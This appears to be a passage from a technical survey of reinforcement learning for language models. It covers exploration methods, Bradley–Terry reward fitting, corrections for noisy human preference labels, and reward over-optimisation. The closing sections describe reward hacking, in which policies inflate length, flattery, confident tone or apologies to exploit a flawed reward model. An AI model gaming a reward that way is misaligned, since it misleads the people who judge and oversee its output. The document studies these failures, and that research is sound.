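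Yue and colleagues' own figures suggest that the amount of training matters. When they compared six algorithms on MATH500, an easier test, every trained model had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. With GRPO, this advantage had disappeared by step 300. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether more training on a larger scale would change the result.

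The dispute also depends on what counts as a new solution, since a language model gives every text some probability. If training raises the chance of picking the right door from 50% to 99% at every doorway, the chance of getting through the corridor rises from one in a million to 82%. Making familiar steps more reliable can therefore produce a complete solution that the base model would practically never have written. Yue and colleagues found that this was rare in the runs they studied, but their results don't rule it out in general.

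*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, which controls task difficulty at each stage. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, which starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. In the corridor, a learner that starts at the last doorway succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that door, it can start one doorway earlier and again succeed about half the time. Someone must supply the worked solution, so the model doesn't have to discover the whole route itself.

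Another method, inspired by Go-Explore, needs no such help. It goes back to points in a solution where the model was most uncertain about the next token and samples new continuations from there. A language model can return to any earlier point exactly, because it only needs the text written so far.

### Which variety is useful

Entropy bonuses have had mixed results as a remedy for entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues tested one on puzzles in which the model must find a combination of coins worth a given total. With 128 attempts at each puzzle, a small model trained with plain GRPO solved all 64 puzzles, but with the bonus it solved only one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus raised the number solved from 57 to 59. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

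One reason is that entropy includes variety among wrong answers. Jin and colleagues compare two policies that are right half the time, each choosing among two correct and two wrong answers. The first gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.25 each. The second gives the correct answers 0.25 each and the wrong ones 0.49 and 0.01. Both have an entropy of 1.09. In 16 attempts, the first policy has a 15% chance of producing its rarer correct answer at least once, while under the second, each correct answer has a 99% chance of appearing.

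*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's most likely answer was still correct for 71.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO and 36.0% for the base model. But its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, was 89.6%, compared with 94.8% for the base model. Entropy was generally higher in wrong answers than in correct ones.

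Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by strategy. Every trained model with a reportable result had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of strategies. But four of the six smaller models had a slightly higher pass@64 than their base model, so a model can lose strategies without solving fewer problems. They trained each model only once, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

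A more selective approach is to encourage variety only among correct answers. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) define "effective entropy" as the sum of −π(y) × ln π(y) over correct answers only. When they added it to GRPO as a bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 58.9% for plain GRPO and 59.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus. Effective entropy also rises when a model gets more answers right, so they checked variety separately by counting the distinct strategies in eight correct answers per problem from each model, across 441 problems. The average was 2.68 strategies per problem with their method and 2.31 with GRPO.

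Jin and colleagues instead give more credit within each group to correct answers that the model was less likely to write. On the coin puzzles, this raised the average number of different correct answers Qwen2.5-7B found per puzzle from 1.75 to 4.17. On four mathematics tests with 4 to 16 attempts per problem, the method solved 46.1% of problems on average, compared with 38.1% for GRPO and 44.9% for the base model. The new method's scores varied by about two points across repeated tests, and the base model was tested only once. This is good evidence that the method avoids the drop in accuracy seen with GRPO, but weak evidence that it improves on the base model.

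Developers can also train directly for pass@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which an answer earns credit for how much it is expected to improve on the best of k − 1 other attempts. For a pass-or-fail task, a correct answer's credit is the probability that all the others fail. With k = 8, this is 0.8% on a problem the model solves half the time and 93% on one it solves 1% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems. The paper's refinement, which makes the updates less noisy, improved pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method with the same aim.

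All these methods rely on a program that checks whether answers are correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study training without such a program, rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the model's own answers. If the majority is wrong, training can remove the correct answer from the model's samples. In their experiment, a bonus for rare answers prevented this collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. They also prove, for a simplified model, that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. Such exploration can keep the correct answer available, but making it more probable than a wrong majority answer requires outside evidence.

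## How is a reward learned from noisy human judgements?

People have to judge the qualities that no program can check. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, so developers usually ask raters to compare responses instead of scoring them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such comparisons as easier to obtain and closer to human intuition. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into rewards.

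### Fitting rewards to choices

The model gives each response y a positive strength, exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. It assumes that raters choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths. The probability of preferring response A to response B is then

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

This probability, p(d), is 50% for a gap d of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. The odds are exp(d), so adding gaps multiplies the odds. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

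Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, and taking minus its logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each comparison then contributes a loss of

−ln p(d),

where d is now the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss is 0.31 if the model already puts the preferred response ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts that response behind by 1. Widening the gap reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p(d), which is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. This rate is the comparison's pull on the rewards. An expected verdict barely changes them, while a surprising one has a strong pull.

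Suppose raters compare three replies, X, Y and Z, ten times per pair. X beats Y 8 times and Z 7 times, and Y beats Z 6 times. In 20 comparisons each, X has 15 wins, Y has 8 and Z has 7. The fit can be done by hand:

1. Start with every reward at 0, which predicts 10 wins for each reply.
2. Change each reward by a tenth of the difference between actual and predicted wins. X rises to 0.5, Y falls to −0.2 and Z falls to −0.3.
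3. Recalculate the predictions and repeat until they match the actual wins.

The fitted rewards are 0.73 for X, −0.29 for Y and −0.44 for Z. They predict that X beats Y 74% of the time (the raters' share was 80%), X beats Z 76% of the time (70%) and Y beats Z 54% of the time (60%). Three rewards cannot reproduce all three of the raters' shares, because odds of 4 to 1 for X over Y and 1.5 to 1 for Y over Z would imply odds of 6 to 1 for X over Z, or 86%.

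In practice, a reward model is a neural network that can score any response to any prompt. People judge most pairs of responses in its training data only a few times, so errors average out only because the network gives similar responses similar scores. If it is trained on the same data too many times, it starts to memorise individual judgements, including mistaken ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a single pass through the data.

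### Why only differences count

Adding 100 to the rewards of X, Y and Z wouldn't change the gaps between them or any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, and that level can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer with a reward of 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1 on another. It may not even be acceptable, since it may only be the best of a bad set.

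Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, but this does not affect which policy is best. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the formula to give r(y) = β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy's probabilities, without a separate reward model.

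The gap between two responses' rewards measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which may differ from how much better it is. If 95 of 100 raters prefer a reply because the other contains a spelling mistake, the gap is ln(95/5) = 2.9. If one reply gives a dangerous drug dose, but only 60 of 100 raters notice and prefer the other, the gap is 0.4.

### Random error

Suppose each recorded verdict has probability q of being the reverse of the rater's real preference, perhaps because the rater clicked the wrong button. A response that the rater prefers with probability p is then recorded as preferred with probability (1 − q)p + q(1 − p). With q = 20%, a 73% preference becomes 64%, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57.

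| True gap | True preference | Observed with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

The better response has the higher learned reward in every row, as it does for any flip rate below 50%. But the smaller gaps make the policy favour the better response less strongly. In the earlier example of a long and a short response with β = 0.5, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.57 lowers the better response's probability from 88% to 76%.

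Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, which can reverse the order of two responses that raters never compared directly. Suppose A's true reward is 3 above C's, and raters compare A with C. B's true reward is 2.5 above C's, but raters compare B and C only with D, whose true reward is halfway between theirs. If 20% of labels are flipped, A's fitted lead over C is 1.22. B's fitted lead over C is the sum of two gaps of 0.69, or 1.38, so the fitted reward wrongly ranks B above A.

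Random error also makes data less informative. If each verdict is flipped with probability q, the majority's margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The number of verdicts needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to its square, so flips multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of verdicts are flipped, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for the data needed to train a policy.

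### Systematic error

Raters' errors can also consistently favour one kind of reply. Suppose a short reply is better than a long one by 0.3, but hurried raters take length as a sign of effort, which adds 0.8 to the long reply's score. They then prefer the long reply 62% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.5 in its favour. The 95% interval for this gap runs from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 verdicts and narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54 with 10,000, so collecting more verdicts makes the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

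The comparisons alone can't reveal the mistake, because they would look the same if long replies really did serve people better. A developer needs other evidence, such as verdicts from experts with time to check each claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests measuring the correlation between length and score, and adding a length penalty if the correlation exceeds 0.3. The penalty removes a bias if length is irrelevant to quality, but it creates a bias against better answers that are longer because they include necessary steps.

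### Real disagreement

A third possibility is that every judgement is sincere and correct for the person who gave it. Suppose 60% of users prefer concise replies to detailed ones by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer detailed ones by the same amount. Concise replies then win 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 58% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.31. Users therefore appear nearly indifferent, although each has a strong preference.

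The same data would result if all users preferred concise replies by a reward gap of 2 and 40% of the labels were flipped. If the developer assumes flips and corrects for them, the fitted gap becomes 2 and the reward no longer reflects the minority's taste. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would write concise replies 98% of the time, compared with 65% without the correction. The developer could distinguish the two explanations by asking the same people to judge the same comparisons again. People with settled tastes would usually repeat their answers, while random errors would affect different comparisons each time.

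Disagreement can also produce preferences that no set of rewards can represent. Suppose three equal groups rank three replies, from best to worst, as X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Each reply has the same number of wins, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that individuals have circular preferences too, and object that the model ignores the wider context in which people judge a response.

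Ye and colleagues address this by training a second, more flexible preference model and using its predictions to reduce the random variation in the reward estimate. They report that judges favoured 77–81% of the resulting responses over those from existing methods on a standard dialogue dataset. But when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, their theory shows only that the method comes closer to the best single reward function. In the example of concise and detailed replies, that reward would still be 0.31.

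Before training, developers often remove examples that raters disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped the 15% of samples on which raters could not reach consensus. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes asking three raters about each pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. This keeps only unanimous pairs, since two out of three is 67%.

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree exaggerates the remaining reward gaps. If 73% of people prefer A to B, three raters all pick A with probability 0.73³ = 0.39 and all pick B with probability 0.27³ = 0.02. The developer discards 59% of such pairs, and A wins 95% of the rest. Requiring unanimity cubes the odds that A wins, so a fitted reward gap of 1 becomes 3. With β = 0.5, a policy that would have favoured A by 7 to 1 then favours it by about 400 to 1.

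*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) questions whether a single reward model can capture such a range of preferences. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, they can learn a separate reward for each group, then use distributionally robust methods to protect the worst-served group.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is the main historical reference point for rater agreement. If every rater picks the more popular response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under this simple assumption, 72.6% agreement means that each contractor picked the more popular response about 84% of the time. A reward model that always identified the more popular response would therefore match only about 84% of individual verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers 68–75% on new comparisons a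 good result and warns that higher figures often come from learning quirks of the labels.

Agreement has not risen dramatically since then. *TaP* (2025) sampled 300 prompts, each with responses from two language models, and found that human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Language models acting as raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, though models trained on similar text may share the same biases. Agreement between people and models was around 80% and reached 90% for some pairs of raters.

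*Omni-Reward* instead reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two answers are equally common, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 85%, while InstructGPT's raw agreement of 72.6% corresponds to an alpha of about 0.45. The *Omni-Reward* raters were a small group of PhD students, who probably agree with each other more than the general public would.

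People also change their judgements of the same pair of responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use remembered information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate would be expected if each person had a stable preference but chose against it 20% of the time in each session, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When the first preference was slight, they chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 18 points, which is consistent with choosing at random.

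These studies used different tasks, so subtracting one agreement rate from another would not show how much disagreement comes from differences in taste. But the self-agreement rate suggests that much of the disagreement can arise without any difference between people.

### What an automatic check can find

Some researchers use software to look for bad labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags a sample when its label conflicts with the confident prediction of a trained classifier. It flagged 39.0% of the samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored each response.

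A flagged label may not be an error, because the classifier may be wrong or the choice may have been close. If the true gap between the two responses' scores is 1, 27% of people sincerely prefer the lower-scoring response, and even a perfect classifier's predictions would differ from their labels.

The way the datasets record preferences probably explains part of the difference between 39.0% and 3.6%. Pan and colleagues study reward models that evaluate one response at a time. In a dataset of comparisons, a good reply is labelled "rejected" if it lost to a better one, so its label can appear wrong when a classifier is given only that reply. HelpSteer scores don't depend on a competing reply in this way.

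Other methods give very different error rates for the labels in HH-RLHF, depending on how each method defines an error. Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results by assuming that 10% of the labels were flipped, while a method that searches for outliers marked only 1.2%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The earliest fix changes the model's predicted probabilities to allow for rater error. Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons in 2017, assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so 5% of answers are flipped, and the predicted probability changes from p(d) to 0.05 + 0.9 × p(d). Without this change, a single mistake on an obvious comparison can distort the fit. If the model scores the rejected response 6 higher than the preferred one, the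 gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.998 under the ordinary loss and 0.04 under the modified one.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead correct the loss. Let L be the ordinary loss for the recorded verdict and L′ the loss for the opposite verdict. The corrected loss is

[(1 − q) × L − q × L′] / (1 − 2q).

If T is the loss on the true verdict and T′ is the loss on its opposite, the numerator is (1 − q)T − qT′ when the label is right, which has probability 1 − q, and (1 − q)T′ − qT when it is wrong, which has probability q. In the average, the T′ terms cancel and T is multiplied by (1 − q)² − q², which equals 1 − 2q. Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2q, leaves T, so the corrected loss is on average the same as with clean labels. In the example with 20% flips, the correction turns the observed 64% back into (0.64 − 0.2)/0.6 = 73%, which restores the gap of 1.

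A common alternative, label smoothing, adds q × L′ instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident about each label, but it shrinks the fitted gap further, from 0.57 to 0.34 in the same example.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a task where a model has to complete film reviews so that they are positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could label comparisons correctly and then flip 40% of the labels at random.

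| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The figures are average rewards after training. The correction recovered everything that DPO had lost and about three quarters of what the reward model had lost. The flips in this test matched the correction's assumptions exactly. On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, GPT-4 compared a 7-billion-parameter model's replies with the dataset's preferred replies. The model's win rate rose by 51% over its starting point with the correction and by 46% without it.

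The correction depends on knowing q. If q is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the fitted gap is 1.71 instead of 1. If the developer assumes 40%, the corrected probability is 119%, and no finite gap fits.

It also adds q/(1 − 2q) to every comparison's pull, so both right and wrong labels affect training more strongly. Right labels outweigh wrong ones on average, but the pull never falls to zero, so a flexible model can keep widening the gap for a pair that appears only once in the data. The proofs avoid this by assuming that the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds.

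The same idea works when right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) uses two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. It corrects the policy update because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which would cancel a simple correction of the rewards themselves. With error rates estimated from data, accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. The rates are easier to estimate in these subjects because the reward model's judgements can be compared with known answers.

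### Treating bad labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are badly wrong. They give each comparison its own adjustment δ, so that the probability of the recorded verdict becomes p(d + δ), and add a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss. The best adjustment is

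δ = the larger of 0 and ln(1/λ − 1) − d.

With λ = 0.5, the adjustment is −d when the model disagrees with the label and 0 otherwise. It limits a comparison's pull to λ. If the model scores the losing response 3 higher than the winning one, the pull falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The developer doesn't need to know the error rate but has to choose λ.

The method can't distinguish a wrong label from an honest minority choice. If raters compare one pair of responses many times without error and the true reward gap is 1, 27% of their judgements will favour the weaker response. The method still treats these judgements as outliers, which raises the fitted gap to 1.49 when λ = 0.5.

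Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as with clean data if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition isn't met if a constant 5% of labels are bad. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every δ stays at zero, which makes the method identical to ordinary fitting. It therefore shows that a few bad labels do limited harm, but not why the method should do better than ordinary fitting.

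The evidence for an advantage comes from experiments. In simulated robot tasks with three types of error, the method beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, though results varied widely between runs. When the researchers reversed the clearest quarter of the comparisons, both policies for a running robot failed, although the robot earned more with the method (21% of what it would have earned with the true reward) than with the ordinary loss (9%).

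On language tasks, Bukharin and colleagues added their adjustment to DPO and used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points. Training once, discarding doubtful comparisons and training again did about as well as the adjustment on summaries, but took twice the compute.

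Pan and colleagues' method also discards responses whose labels differ from those of similar responses, removing the same share of the data as Cleanlab flagged. With 20% simulated flips, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's labels, up from 9%. The effect on a policy trained with such a reward was smaller, with one safety score rising from 0.727 to 0.745. They acknowledge that the filter may miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. A preference for long replies is such a pattern, because it affects the labels of similar responses in similar ways.

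### Error rates that vary by example

Raters probably make more mistakes when comparing two long technical answers than two short greetings. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison, which is the probability that its label is reversed. A small model predicts this rate from the length of the responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the gap between their rewards. Training alternates between updating the small model and updating the policy. A comparison with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect on the policy, and above 50% training can treat the label as reversed.

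After 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored responses, were flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the new method identified the better response in 70.8% of clean test comparisons. Plain DPO reached 51.9%, and the correction for a fixed flip rate reached 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The new method had a much smaller advantage in the quality of written responses, with a win rate against the starting model of 69.8%, compared with 64.4% for plain DPO.

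The test favoured the method because labels were flipped using a formula similar to the method's own. Every label whose predicted flip rate exceeded a threshold was flipped, so the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn to correct in training. Human errors are unlikely to be so regular. The regularity of the flips probably explains why accuracy was no lower with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%.

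Flexible error rates also make it harder to separate errors from preferences. If people choose A over B 30% of the time, A may really be less popular, or 90% may prefer A while 75% of the labels are flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that training finds the right error rates if the reward is already accurate, but the method is supposed to learn that reward. Their features also ignore which response is longer, so the method can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favour the longer response.

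*RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. It raised win rates on a standard test by up to 7.0%, and in theory it can recover how reliable each rater is if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A rater with unusual but sincere tastes may look unreliable, because their labels disagree with the model's predictions as often as a careless rater's would.

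Better labels avoid some of these ambiguities. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a set of human-verified comparisons to guide language models in labelling many more. These guided labels matched the verified ones more often than labels from people or language models working alone. The paper also reports that verified data with clear instructions substantially improved reward models on every benchmark tested. Verification helps most where an answer can be checked, since raters may not be experts in every kind of mathematics or programming problem. It can't settle whether a concise reply is better than a detailed one when people want different things.

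## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against an estimated reward?

Even a carefully fitted reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out during training, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, and a response is more likely to have a high score if the model overrates it.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good responses to a prompt, each with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Every score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 on average. A developer who picks the top response and believes its score will therefore overestimate its quality by about 2.5 on average, and the response will be no better than one picked at random.

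*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that selecting the option with the highest estimate causes this disappointment even when no individual estimate is biased. When the options are equally good, the average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average overstatement can never be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

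The problem is smaller when the options really differ in value. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest score belongs to the best option 73% of the time and overstates the winner's value by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the 0.54 figure as a correction to their original paper, which had reported 0.22.

Now suppose the true quality of the 100 responses also varies, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the top score averages 3.55. On average, the real part of the winner's lead is

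variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error),

which is one half here. The winner's true reward averages 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the lead would be real.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round produces four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions on a small test. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and various test sizes, the formula's predictions were off by about six percentage points on average. When loops reused the same 16 questions in every round, their final scores on those questions exceeded their accuracy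 on new questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they reused 256 questions.

Luck of this kind makes the score overstate the true reward, but picking the best-scoring response from a larger set still raises the true reward on average. The best-scoring of 10,000 responses would have an average score of 5.45 and an average true reward of 2.72, compared with a true reward of 1.77 for the best-scoring of 100. Harder selection lowers the true reward only if the errors follow some other pattern.

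### How more training can lower quality

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and people would find them acceptable 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times this acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Only the third response has the feature, with a value of 1, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

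The reward looks reliable on the reference policy's responses, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.82. The table shows the effect of weakening the KL penalty when a developer trains the best policy for each penalty.

| β | Share of third response | Average learned reward | Acceptable responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 74% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 82% | 0.32 |
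| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 78% | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 63% | 1.72 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 47% | 3.05 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second response with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second response has nearly disappeared, the policy can raise its score only by giving the third response more often. The learned reward rises with each row, while the share of acceptable responses rises and then falls. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

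If the developer collects comparisons of the reference policy's responses, only about 4% of pairs will include the third response, so people provide the least evidence about the response that training eventually favours. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this can happen even with an accurate model and randomly assigned treatments. In its example, a straight line fits the past data almost perfectly, but the treatment it ranks best has no benefit.

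Responses unlike those people judged can also get the highest scores because their scores are less certain. Suppose 50 familiar responses have a true reward of 0 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 50 unfamiliar ones have a true reward of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest familiar score averages 1.1 and the highest unfamiliar score averages 3.5. A developer who picks the response with the highest score will almost always get an unfamiliar one, which has a lower true reward.

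*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and unnecessary length among the other common results.

### The experiment that measured the curve

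Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge responses from many stages of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced these human judges with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

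They optimised against each proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

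- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural unit because moving a normal distribution by m standard deviations creates a divergence of m²/2. A divergence of 2 can therefore raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most 2 standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 by at most 4.

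For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain returns to zero at d = 5. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gradually because ln d grows more slowly than d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

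With larger proxies, the true reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results for different proxy sizes by holding the coefficient *a* constant and letting *b* fall as the proxy grew. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but going through the same data four times did not.

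A larger policy gained less from training, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that people judged. They link the coefficient *a* to ordinary selection on noise, which reduces the gain but can't reverse it. The experiment doesn't cover errors in human labels, because the gold model's labels matched the true reward by definition.

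### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

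Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

Once K exceeds about ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support moving the policy further. Doubling the number of comparisons raises ln M by only 0.69, so the policy can usefully move only slightly further.

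Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters, and found the peak for each proxy when choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, ln M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. The two logarithmic formulas are hard to tell apart from those results, but √(ln M) fitted better for larger proxies. The pattern also held when labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, so the formula still has to be tested with reinforcement learning and human judgements.

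The same problem occurs when the reward is based on written grading criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and tested on a separate medical benchmark. Its benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training measure kept rising to 72%. In a similar test in science, the score fell 22 points from its peak.

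The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some reward errors can help. Underrating mediocre responses, for example, can speed up training because it steers the policy away from them sooner. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

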